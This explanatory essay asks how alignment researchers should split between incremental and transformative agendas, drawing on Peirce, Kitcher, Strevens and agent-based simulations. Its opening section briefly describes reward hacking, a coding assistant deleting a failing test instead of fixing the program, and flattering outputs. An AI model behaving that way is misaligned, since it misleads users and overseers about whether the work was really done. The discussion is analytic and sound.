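# How to divide alignment researchers between incremental and transformative work

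## The question, and the two kinds of alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. This is difficult because engineers train large language models rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They adjust billions of internal numbers until a model's outputs score well on a measure that only roughly captures what they want. In today's systems, this gap leads to flattery, or to a coding assistant deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. Many people in the field worry more about future systems far more capable than any person, which might pursue goals their developers never meant to give them and which people might no longer be able to correct.

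The alignment field is small and may have little time, so it matters what its researchers work on. Incremental work has a good chance of producing a modest, usable result within months or a few years. Transformative work, also called high-variance work, has a small chance of producing a very large advance, such as a general theory of how to align AI. Researchers mostly choose between agendas, which are lines of research with a shared goal and method that a newcomer can join. The question is how many researchers should join agendas of each kind.

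### An example of each

In much of a modern model's training, the model attempts tasks and a grader, which is either a program or another model, gives each attempt a numerical reward. Sometimes the model finds a way to earn a high reward without doing the task, and training then reinforces the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking. A small team can do useful incremental work on this problem, perhaps within weeks, by collecting examples of such tricks, rewriting the grader to catch them, training again and counting how many remain. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations, according to the podcast host Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. But Christiano doesn't give any single current approach a better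 than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything.

One example of transformative work is the mathematics of idealised agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, spent years on questions such as how a reasoner should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. A full answer might let developers know before they build a system whether its goals would remain stable. But researchers might never find one, or it might not apply to real systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) notes that this foundations work concentrates on a unified agent. If powerful AI turned out to be a loose collection of modules instead, even a correct theory of unified agents could be of little help.

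Incremental and transformative work can each be experimental or theoretical, though these two examples might suggest otherwise. An attempt to reverse-engineer a large neural network completely, so that someone could trace every output to the mechanism behind it, is entirely experimental and still a long shot. A theorist who extends a known proof to a slightly wider class of problems is doing incremental work.

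Incremental work is also different from short-term work. *Short-term* can refer to how soon a project yields something or to how soon the danger it addresses will arrive, and a project can be short-term in one sense but not the other. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) proposes a set of concrete software projects that bear on "oracle AI", a hypothetical advanced system that only answers questions. The projects are practical, but the paper describes the time horizon of the concern behind them as uncertain. It also concedes that looking for existing research goals that fit the theory of superintelligence will not cover every problem. Transformative work can also be quick. In Patel's summary, Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves find the solution during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. That approach depends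 on an enormous advance, and it could succeed or fail within a year or two.

Other divisions within the field also do not match the one between incremental and transformative work. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes a deep division between behavioural approaches, which work on what a model does, and representational ones, which work on what goes on inside it. Representational work includes both complete reverse-engineering of a model and a simple detector for one known kind of misbehaviour, which a team might build in a month.

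### Tractability, importance and feedback

To compare agendas, people in the field usually ask about two quantities. Importance is how much it would help if the problem were solved. Tractability is how much progress an extra unit of effort is expected to bring. A little notation makes the relation between them exact. Let *p*(*n*) be the chance that an agenda succeeds when *n* researchers work on it (its return function), and let *v* be the amount by which success would lower the risk of catastrophe. Then the value of one more researcher is

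*v* × [*p*(*n* + 1) − *p*(*n*)].

The first factor is importance and the second is tractability. Tractability depends on *n*, so it changes as more people work on the problem.

Suppose one more person on an incremental agenda raises its chance of success by 2 percentage points, and success would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 point. The expected reduction in risk is 0.02 points. Suppose also that one more person on a transformative agenda raises its chance of success by only 0.1 points, but success would lower the risk by 30 points. The expected reduction is then 0.03 points, so the next researcher should go to the transformative agenda. But if success there would lower the risk by only 15 points, the expected reduction falls to 0.015 points, and the next researcher should go to the incremental agenda. The answer therefore depends on *v*, the amount by which success would lower the risk,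 and *v* is by far the hardest of these numbers to check.

Feedback affects the other factor. Feedback here means evidence, soon after a piece of work, of whether it succeeded by its own measure. The team with the new grader gets plenty of it, since they can see whether the count of reward hacks falls. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues for creating more work of this sort, because concrete problems, in the form of challenges or benchmarks, would allow progress by trial and error. Safety research could then use the experimental methods that have driven the rest of AI.

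The phrase "by its own measure" matters because the measure is normally a proxy task, which researchers can score on today's models and use as a stand-in for the goal they care about. On its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic described its alignment measurements of its leading models as focused on "relatively surface-level properties". A good score on such a measure shows that researchers are making progress on a problem, but it is much weaker evidence that solving the problem would help with a superintelligence. Critics of quick-feedback work therefore accuse it of streetlighting, which means working where progress is easy to see instead of where the answer is likely to be.

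### Additive and threshold payoffs

The formula above also assumes an additive payoff, in which any progress on an agenda lowers the risk, regardless of what happens elsewhere. With a threshold payoff, progress lowers the risk only if some result is good enough.

Whether progress is additive or must reach a threshold can change which agenda ranks higher. Suppose an incremental agenda will certainly deliver two units of progress, while a transformative one has a 10 percent chance of delivering ten units and otherwise delivers none. If progress is additive, the incremental agenda is better, with an expected value of two units against one. If safety requires five units, the incremental agenda alone cannot achieve it, while the transformative one has a 10 percent chance. Thresholds don't always favour transformative work, however, because the incremental agenda would be certain to succeed if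 safety required only two units.

The same safety research can have both kinds of payoff, depending on what people want from it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models an AI company under a regulator who has promised to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety knowledge has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Five halvings would remove 97 percent of the danger. That is a large improvement for anyone who just wants a lower chance of catastrophe, but the remaining danger would still be about 1.8 times the ceiling, and the regulator's promise would be broken. Much of the disagreement about incremental alignment work seems similar. People who expect many partial safeguards to add up see steady gains, while people who think control of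 a superintelligence either holds or fails see progress that still falls short of what is needed.

### Believing in an agenda and working on it

Even if every alignment researcher agreed about which agenda was best, they should not necessarily all work on it. One more person adds little to an agenda that already has plenty of people, but may add a lot to the second-best agenda if nobody is working on it. A researcher can correctly believe that one agenda has a better chance of success and that they will do more good on another, so a field can spread out without anyone holding a false belief.

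Philosophers of science know this as the distinction between belief and pursuit. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, cites Larry Laudan for it and raises some doubts about it. Kitcher imagines the chemists of 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory (that burning things give off a special substance) and Lavoisier's new chemistry. In the morning the evidence stands at 51 to 49 for phlogiston. At noon an experiment reverses the figures, and every rational chemist changes sides. Kitcher calls such a community badly run. With the evidence so close, it would do better to keep some people on each theory.

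A simple fix is for everyone to believe the better-supported theory while some people pursue the other one. Kitcher argues that this begins to make sense only when a scientist sees herself as a member of a community and wants the community to reach the truth. If a chemist's aim is to hold true beliefs herself, she has reason to pursue the better-supported theory too, because work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. If she wants the community to reach the truth, she can agree in advance that someone may have to pursue the weaker theory, and that she may be the one. Kitcher then works out mathematically which split serves such a community best.

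Kitcher's worry has less force for alignment than for chemistry, because better graders and a theory of agents could both work, whereas the phlogiston and oxygen theories could not both be right. A researcher can therefore work on a theory of agents without saying or thinking anything false about better graders. She does need to know roughly how many people are already working on each, and to be willing to accept worse odds of personal success.

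Headcounts are therefore poor evidence of what researchers believe. Researchers may be spread evenly across agendas even though they all agree on which is best, or concentrated in one even though many of them privately think the neglected agenda matters more.

### How much time there may be

The question is more pressing because several well-known forecasters now think the field may have very few years. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on the AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the shortest timelines, had put the chance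 of this before 2029 at 50 percent. The update followed an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution.

Others are less sure. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent, while Erdil put it at around 20 percent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Recent experience gives some reason not to rely on the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical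 questions, had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less. But 18 months is a short record, and it doesn't establish that the fastest forecasts will be right over the next 18 months.

The spread of these forecasts matters as much to the division of researchers as the early dates do. A theory that needs ten years would come too late if the decisive systems arrive in 2027, but with time to spare if Erdil's median is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, responds to this uncertainty by calling for an "anytime" approach that developers could put in place if timelines turn out to be short. This supports having some incremental work ready at all times, but doesn't settle how many people should do it.

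### Two questions, and very little formal work on them

What split of researchers between incremental and transformative agendas gives the field its best chance of success? Does quick feedback bias what researchers believe about importance? The second question matters to the first because even a perfect rule for dividing people needs a value of *v* for each agenda. In the invented case above, researchers who estimated the transformative agenda's importance at half its true value would assign the next person to the wrong agenda, even if they applied the rule correctly.

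Searches in December 2026 found no published formal model of this split fitted to alignment researchers. The closest is in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to the paper on ceilings. It divides an AI company's computing power between research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to customers, starting from shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. In its main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, most heavily at the beginning, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. But the model treats safety research as a single stock of knowledge, with no rival agendas and no choice between a likely small result and an unlikely large one. Most of the earlier work that Gan reviews also treats safety as one thing, traded against speed or consumption.

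Informal arguments address the choice between agendas. The Future of Life Institute article recommends a portfolio that includes a line of research if it helps cover the reasonable assumptions about what advanced AI will be like, and it names some neglected assumptions, such as modular systems. This is a reason to have someone work on each assumption, but it doesn't give a way to decide whether to assign two people or two hundred.

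That choice would be hard to quantify even with a suitable model. Gan writes that the overall productivity of safety research is a number "that nobody knows". A model of the split would need even more information, including a return function for each agenda and a value for that agenda's success. The worked numbers here therefore illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of how many people any agenda should have.

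## Models of returns and rewards: how many researchers each agenda should get

### Peirce's rule

In his 1879 *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out a general rule for dividing a fixed budget of money, time and energy among several investigations. The rule depends on diminishing returns: a little effort brings a lot of valuable knowledge when an investigation is new, but each later addition takes more resources and is worth less. One should therefore begin with the investigation that gives the most value for the resources spent, and stay with it until its return falls to the initial return of a second. From then on, one should carry both forward at rates that keep their returns equal, until a third becomes just as worthwhile. Peirce also put the rule in roughly these plain terms in a passage posted by an online library as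 *§23. Economy of Research* (2004).

The rule works because if the last hour spent on one problem brings less than an extra hour on another would, moving that hour raises the total. Economists would now say that the marginal value of effort should be equal everywhere. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), Peirce wrote his note less than a decade after economists introduced marginal analysis, and philosophers then overlooked it for about a century. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, suggests that economics in its modern, scientific form may have begun with Peirce's note.

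Peirce later advised funders to keep existing research going for as long as the trained people and equipment last, but to put new money mainly into new fields, because they will probably yield more and for longer. In alignment, this would mean leaving established teams where they are and sending newcomers to neglected agendas. The advice is only good if a new field is productive from the start, and some may not be.

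### Kitcher's optimum

Kitcher applied the same idea to how many researchers should work on each approach. In his example, a community of chemists wants to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that an individual has better odds with the photographs, so everyone uses them. In Kitcher's story, only model-building could have found the structure, so the problem remains unsolved.

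To find the community optimum, Kitcher gives each method a return function. The simplest is

*p*(*n*) = *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)).

The plain *p* on the right is a ceiling, the chance of success with unlimited researchers. *k* measures how quickly the chance of success approaches that ceiling as researchers are added. If *k* is 0.05, each new researcher closes about 5 percent of the remaining gap, so each adds a little less than the one before.

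Now suppose that *N* researchers choose between two agendas with the same *k* and with ceilings *p*₁ and *p*₂. If *n* of them join the first, the last person on each agenda adds the same amount when

*kp*₁e^(−*kn*) = *kp*₂e^(−*k*(*N* − *n*)).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Kitcher's result:

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, *k* = 0.05, an incremental agenda with a ceiling of 50 percent and a transformative one with a ceiling of 20 percent. The formula gives (5 + 0.92)/0.1, or about 59 people on incremental work, which leaves 41 for transformative work. The field's chance of success is then 65 percent. If everyone joined the incremental agenda because it has the higher ceiling, the chance would be 50 percent.

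If the researchers join one at a time, the first adds 2.4 percentage points on the incremental agenda but would add only 1.0 on the transformative one. Incremental work is the better choice for the first 18. By then the next person would add about as much on either agenda, and the remaining 82 should divide evenly. If all 100 join the incremental agenda instead, the last adds less than 0.02 points, about a fiftieth of what that person could have added as the first researcher on the transformative agenda.

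So in this model the better agenda gets half the field plus a fixed number of people, here about nine, however large the field is. In a field of 1,000, 509 people should do incremental work and 491 should do transformative work. In a field of fewer than about 18, everyone should do incremental work.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Kitcher counts every success as equally good, which makes sense when researchers are looking for the one structure of a molecule. In alignment, a transformative success might be worth much more than an incremental one. If the two values add, one can multiply each ceiling by the value of success and use the same formula. If a transformative success would lower the risk five times as much as an incremental one, the best split becomes 43 to 57. Each further doubling of the transformative agenda's relative importance moves about seven more people to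 it.

That makes the field's decision less sensitive to importance than one might expect. If the field thought transformative success was worth 2.5 times as much when it was really worth five times, it would split 50 to 50 instead of 43 to 57 and lose about half a percent of the expected benefit. This holds only because 100 people nearly close the gap on both agendas. With *k* = 0.01, where each person closes only 1 percent of the gap, the same mistake moves about 35 people and loses 8 percent of the expected benefit. If the two successes are equally valuable and *k* is 0.01, the best split puts 96 people on the incremental agenda, and dividing the field gains almost nothing. The case for dividing therefore depends heavily on *k*, which nobody has measured for any alignment agenda.

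Transformative work might also respond more slowly to added researchers than incremental work does. Kitcher allows for such differences, though his formula doesn't include them. A somewhat slower response can mean that an agenda should get more people. If *k* stays at 0.05 for the incremental agenda and falls to 0.02 for the transformative one, the transformative agenda's best share rises from 41 people to about 45, because its returns diminish more slowly as people join. If its *k* falls to 0.005, it should get only about 32, because even a large group there would achieve little.

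Kitcher also assumes that the two methods never both succeed. He calls this assumption nontrivial but says that dropping it would leave the conclusions qualitatively similar. In the example, the assumption makes the gain from dividing researchers look larger. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, and one success is enough, the best split is 64 to 36 and the chance of success is 57 percent. That is 7 points better than putting everyone on incremental work, compared with 15 points under Kitcher's assumption. The gain is smaller because some of the transformative successes now come in cases where incremental work also succeeds.

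Peirce also noticed that when one kind of knowledge can replace another, each deserves less effort, and that when two kinds are useful only together, the less rewarding one deserves more. If safety required both agendas to succeed, the best split would be 50 to 50, whatever their ceilings. So to use the formula, the field must first decide whether a theory of agents would replace better graders or need them.

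### Agendas that need a critical mass

The curve so far is steepest at the beginning, so the first person on a neglected agenda always adds the most. Kitcher doubts that this is always realistic. One person may achieve almost nothing on a method that becomes productive once a team has built tools and trained newcomers. His second return function is S-shaped. If *m* is the number of people an agenda needs to reach its ceiling, the function is

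*p*(*n*) = *p*[3(*n*/*m*)² − 2(*n*/*m*)³] for *n* below *m*, and *p* from then on.

Suppose each agenda needs 25 people and the ceilings are 50 and 20 percent, as before. With all 100 researchers on incremental work, the chance of success is 50 percent. If one person moves to the transformative agenda, the field's chance rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If 25 move together, it rises by 20 points, and the incremental agenda loses nothing because the 75 people who remain are more than it needs. Someone who tried the transformative agenda alone could therefore easily conclude that it was hopeless.

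Heads of laboratories can help here because they can move several people at once. In the example, a laboratory of ten people adds 7 points to the field's chance of success by changing agenda. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" can make a scientific community more flexible. For alignment, this is a reason to fund a new transformative agenda as a team from the beginning, and not to spread people thinly across several. Five transformative agendas with five people each would together add about 10 points, while putting all 25 people on one of them would add 20.

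Whether the field should divide at all depends on how *m* compares with the field's size. If each agenda needs fewer than half of the researchers, both can reach their ceilings. If each needs 60 out of 100, the best split is about 55 to 45, and neither reaches its ceiling. If each needs the whole field or more, everyone should join the better agenda. Alignment probably includes some agendas that need few researchers and others that need many. A single mathematician can prove a theorem about idealised agents, but a complete account of the mechanisms in a large neural network seems much more likely to need a large team.

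### Researchers competing for a prize

Knowing the best split is not the same as reaching it. Peirce ended the note of 1879 by remarking that the calculation assumes people want the truth, and that the economics are entirely different when they want personal distinction. Kitcher worked out what happens in that case. Suppose whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone on the successful agenda has an equal chance of being that person. A self-interested researcher then compares not how much she would add to each agenda but how large her share would be. People stop switching when the shares are about equal:

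*p*₁(*n*)/*n* = *p*₂(*N* − *n*)/(*N* − *n*).

With the first, steadily flattening return function, this happens at 79 people on incremental work and 21 on transformative work. Each of them then has a chance of about 0.6 percent of winning. (Kitcher's shortcut, *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂), would give 71, but it works only when both agendas are close to their ceilings. A transformative agenda with 29 people is still well short of its ceiling.)

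Competition puts too many people on incremental work because each newcomer gains a chance of the prize partly by reducing colleagues' chances. The 79th person on the incremental agenda has the same 0.6 percent chance of the prize as everyone else there, but raises the field's chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points. The same person would raise it by 0.34 points on the transformative agenda.

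| How researchers divide | Incremental | Transformative | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the better agenda | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone competes for a shared prize | 79 | 21 | 62% |
| Half join each agenda | 50 | 50 | 64% |
| Community optimum | 59 | 41 | 65% |

Kitcher concluded that ambition can help science. People who want fame avoid crowded methods, so they do better as a group than high-minded people who all follow the most promising one. This is true in the example, where the prize recovers most of the value lost when everyone chooses the same agenda. But splitting the field in half would do slightly better than the prize, and it requires no information about the agendas.

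With S-shaped returns, the prize may not draw anyone to the transformative agenda. If all 100 researchers are on the incremental agenda, each has a 0.5 percent chance of winning, while one who switched alone would have less than 0.1 percent. If a laboratory of ten switched together, each member would have a 0.7 percent chance. Others would then gain by following, until the split reached about 72 to 28 and both agendas were at their ceilings. A single laboratory's move can therefore raise the field's chance of success from 50 percent to 70 percent, but only if somebody has the authority to move the laboratory.

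### Credit for being first, and herding

Science has something like Kitcher's prize. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else working towards it gets little or nothing, however close they were. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule makes sense as a way to allocate researchers, especially when a second success brings society little beyond the first.

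Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme called Marge, which pays scientists according to how much they add to their own project's chance of success. In the worked example, Marge produces the 59 to 41 split. But if both agendas might succeed and the second success is worth nothing, the best split is 64 to 36, so under Marge slightly too many people work on the agenda less likely to succeed. The priority rule favours the agenda more likely to succeed, which Strevens argues brings the community closer to the best split.

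How close the priority rule comes to the best split depends on how the winners share the credit. Suppose everyone on the winning agenda has an equal chance of the prize, and that when both agendas would succeed, either is equally likely to come first. The rule then moves researchers in the right direction but moves too many. The split becomes 86 to 14 instead of the 64 to 36 that is best for the field, and the chance of success falls from 57 to 54 percent.

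Alignment may not meet Strevens's condition, because a second safeguard may catch failures that the first one misses, whereas a second laboratory that finds the same molecular structure adds nothing. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens discusses an intermediate case in which two cures for the same disease help partly different patients. Together the cures do more good than either alone, but less than the sum of the two. Many alignment methods are probably like this, so rewarding only the first success would undervalue the second.

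The 2013 paper is also more cautious about credit in general. Strevens defines herding as one research programme having many more people than the optimum, and considers several ways it could arise under the priority rule. In one, scientists are biased towards a programme he calls predictive. A braking effect may dampen the bias, but some herding remains because more scientists still join than the programme's merits warrant. Strevens compares this outcome with the choices of an imaginary Superintendent who assigns scientists using a best guess at the return functions. Real funding agencies try to draw people into neglected areas, but he thinks their power is minuscule compared with the Superintendent's.

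Other philosophers have questioned whether the priority rule deserves even this qualified defence. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) points out that the defence relies on published findings being replicable, while the rule discourages researchers from replicating them. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that the case for the rule changes once one considers how news of a discovery spreads through a community. The replication objection seems especially serious for alignment, where a safeguard that works only for its inventors could do harm if developers relied on it.

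### Why competition crowds the "hot" areas

Kitcher's example has one prize, but economists have studied the more general case in which researchers choose among problems of different value. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) model a fixed number of researchers who compete for the rewards of solving open problems. They find that too many go into "hot" areas, the ones with the highest expected return per researcher.

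Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems. A researcher working alone solves either problem with probability *p*. Two working on the same problem solve it with probability *q*, which is less than 2*p* because they partly duplicate each other's work. Suppose *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.75, and one problem, the hot one, is worth 1.5 and the other is worth 1. If both researchers work on the hot problem, the expected total is 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13. If they separate, it is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.25, so they should separate. But each expects half the total, about 0.56, from sharing the hot problem and only 0.5 from moving to the other, so neither moves. With these probabilities, having both work on the hot problem gives the highest expected total only if it is worth at least twice as much as the other, but competing researchers will both choose it once it is worth a third more.

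Hopenhayn and Squintani think that the losses over time can be far larger than this. When somebody solves a problem, everyone else working on it loses something by having to move elsewhere, so the total loss is larger when the problem was more crowded. Competitors also rush, because they know that somebody else will take a good problem if they leave it for later. A planner could wait, knowing that the problem will still be valuable. In alignment, the argument for patience is weaker, because a problem left for later may still be open when dangerous systems arrive.

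A research area can be hot without being important. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that hot research may consist of incremental innovations in a fertile area, and that a very valuable innovation often has a low chance of success. In the worked example, too, the incremental agenda is the crowded one. They also describe a follow-up by Lee, who found that a more valuable innovation may attract too few researchers if it is harder to achieve. If alignment's transformative agendas are both more valuable and harder, competition alone will probably leave them with too few researchers.

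The overcrowding might not arise if researchers could switch problems at no cost and never duplicated each other's work. It would then be best for everyone to work on the most valuable problem and move on together to the next. Patents don't fix overcrowding, because they reward people only after they have solved a problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidies for less profitable or less feasible lines of research. An alignment funder could do something similar by paying more for work on agendas with few people.

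### What researchers would have to know

These models assume that every scientist knows how many people work on each project and how adding more would change its chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens when scientists lack this knowledge. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with the same maximum chance of success. When the scientists had full information and were rewarded under Marge, they divided themselves much as Strevens's model predicts.

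Muldoon and Weisberg then scattered the scientists over a surface 35 units wide and let each see only colleagues within a certain radius. A radius of about 24 units covered everyone. At 12 units or less, most scientists worked on the easier project, a severe misallocation for a community of that size. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees only a few colleagues on the easier project overestimates what she would add to it, because she can't see the many others who have reasoned the same way.

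Disagreement about how hard the projects were did less damage. Each scientist received a personal estimate of each project's easiness, scattered around the true values of 0.02 and 0.03. When the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.005, 1 percent of the scientists wrongly joined the easier project. When it was 0.02, as large as the harder project's true value, 7 percent did. But with only 50 scientists, about 17 percent wrongly joined the harder project, even at the smallest level of disagreement. A small field may therefore make different mistakes from a large one.

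Muldoon and Weisberg also raise a philosophical objection to the return functions. They argue that a project rests on either good or faulty assumptions, so its real chance of success is either one or zero. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, for example, were never going to find the true principles of chemical reactions, however many of them there were. Any probability in between must describe someone's willingness to bet, which will vary from person to person.

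Kitcher had anticipated part of this. He holds that scientists do have a rough sense of whether a method has too many people or too few, and that replacing this sense with exact probabilities is an ordinary idealisation, like those philosophers make when they analyse evidence. Disagreement about the odds may even be useful. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola 2015) cites Alvin Goldman's point that scientists who estimate the odds differently may spread out across methods even without a prize. But Viola adds that scientists may also all agree on a wrong estimate, in which case they lose this benefit.

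The criticism weakens the claim that self-interest will find the right split more than it weakens the case for splitting. Muldoon and Weisberg think that science is often right to pursue more than one approach. In the worked example, dividing the field in half requires no knowledge of the return functions and comes within a percentage point of the optimum. Their finding about limited vision also suggests a simple remedy. Where researchers don't know what others are working on, somebody can count the people on each agenda and publish the numbers. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that in a small, close-knit field everyone may already know.

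### Success that is hard to recognise

Kitcher's assumption that researchers can tell whether any answer a method delivers is correct fits alignment particularly badly. A chemist can check a proposed structure, but nobody can yet check directly whether a method would keep a superintelligence under control. This is less of a problem for incremental work because it gets quicker feedback.

Suppose, in the worked example, that some transformative successes would prove their worth too late for the researchers behind them to get any credit. The best split for the community stays at 59 to 41, because those successes still help, but the prize now rewards only successes that people recognise in time. If they would recognise fewer than about half of the transformative ones in time, a self-interested researcher does better to stay on the incremental agenda even when nobody is working on the other. Ambition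 then no longer spreads researchers across the two agendas, and the whole field ends up on incremental work, with a 50 percent chance of success instead of 65.

There may also be no prize, because a researcher who helped to prevent a catastrophe might never be able to show that it would otherwise have happened. She can count only on the ordinary rewards of a career, such as jobs, publications and reputation, and these come sooner to people with results.

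On the other hand, many people presumably go into alignment because they want the problem solved, whoever solves it. Kitcher doubted models that rely on this much altruism. But if each altruist works where one more person would add most to the field's chance of success, they will reach the 59 to 41 split without a prize. To do this, they need a reasonable idea of the return functions as well as the headcounts.

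Alignment researchers also disagree about what would count as success, and Kitcher's model of competition for a prize assumes that they agree. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that when a field has several standards, the size of the prize depends on how many people accept the standard behind it. Scientists who share a standard still compete, but they all gain when their camp grows. In the simulations, each scientist chooses among five camps by adding her own preference for each camp to *c* times its share of past output, where *c* sets how much size matters. When *c* is zero, the camps stay about equal. At 0.75, with older scientists dying and new ones replacing them, one camp grew to more than 40 percent of the field and later lost its lead. At 1 or above, one camp takes over the whole field and keeps it.

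De Langhe and Greiff deliberately leave the quality of the work out of their model, so a camp can win without being right. We can't learn from the model how strong this effect is in alignment. But if hiring, funding and publication favour work that the largest camp recognises, that camp's growth could outweigh the incentive to leave a crowded agenda.

Kitcher also assumes a fixed number of interchangeable researchers who are free to move between agendas. Real researchers have invested years in particular skills, so Viola argues that efforts to improve the division of labour should focus on training and recruitment, before people specialise. This could be enough in a growing field. If 100 people were already doing incremental work and the return functions were those of the worked example, the best split for 200 people would be about 109 incremental to 91 transformative. The field could reach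 that split without anyone changing agenda if nine of the next 100 recruits went into incremental work and the rest into transformative work.

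## Computer simulations of how research communities search

Finding Kitcher's optimum requires knowing every agenda's return function in advance. Researchers instead learn how good an approach is by trying it and by reading other people's results, and computer simulations can include this learning. The programmer gives each simulated scientist a rule for choosing what to try next, lets the scientists react to one another's results, and counts how often the group finds the best option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), these simulations suit communities that are often too complex for equations, for instance because their members differ in what they believe, whom they talk to and how they work.

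### A landscape of research approaches

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represent a research topic as a map of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one approach, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, method of analysis and background theory. Similar approaches are next to each other. The height of a square is the significance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the map is flat, with a height of zero, but there are two smooth hills. Scientists start at random places on the flat ground and know only about the squares close to them. On each turn they follow one of three rules:

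- Controls work alone. They keep going while the ground rises, step back and turn in a random direction when it falls, and occasionally change direction on the flat.
- Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own. Otherwise they try an unvisited square.
- Mavericks move to a neighbouring square that nobody has visited, and turn back if they find themselves going downhill.

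Mavericks did far better than controls or followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, taking 80 turns on average. Ten controls found both in 95 percent of runs but took 6,075 turns on average when they succeeded. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers did so in only 12 percent of runs.

Weisberg and Muldoon also measured how much of the two hills each group visited. A group of 400 followers covered 17 percent, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28 percent. They thought the mavericks helped partly by leaving trails that led stuck followers to better ground. Groups made up entirely of mavericks did best in the simulation. Weisberg and Muldoon still concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks, but this depends on an assumption they did not simulate, that mavericks cost more.

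A maverick in the simulation chooses an approach because nobody has tried it, but an untried approach may be only a small variation on a familiar one. Mavericks are therefore not necessarily doing transformative work, so the simulation doesn't show that alignment needs mostly incremental researchers and a few transformative ones. The simulation also turned out to contain mistakes.

### Errors in the program

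*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson 2015) found that two of the three rules in the original program did not match their descriptions. Controls on flat ground stood still 98 percent of the time. Followers could move to a visited square of the same height as their own, although the published rule required a higher one. A follower on flat ground would therefore take one step, detect its own earlier visit to the square behind it, step back, and repeat this forever.

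The corrected results for ten scientists look very different. The times are averages over the runs in which the group found both peaks.

| Rule | Found both peaks, original | Turns, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Turns, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | none succeeded | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The controls, who ignored everyone else, now did best. They also did best in groups of 100, visiting 67 percent of the hills within 200 turns, compared with 37 percent for mavericks and 23 percent for followers. Alexander and colleagues reported no error in the maverick rule, although mavericks also found both peaks less often in the team's runs.

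The stimulating effect of mavericks on followers also disappeared. Alexander and colleagues counted the two groups' discoveries separately and found that 100 followers covered 23 percent of the hills by themselves and 21 percent after 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group still covered more ground than the followers alone, but only because it contained more scientists.

They then tried more complicated landscapes, in which a scientist's approach is a list of yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on several others. In one version, with 96 choices that each depended on eight others in an unpredictable way, copying colleagues' successful changes made almost no difference to how good the scientists' final approaches were. In another, where similar approaches had similar values, copying cut the time to reach a good approach from about 995 steps to 253. Alignment probably includes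 both situations. A change to a grader that helps one company may do nothing for another that trains its models differently, while a better way to detect reward hacking might help everyone.

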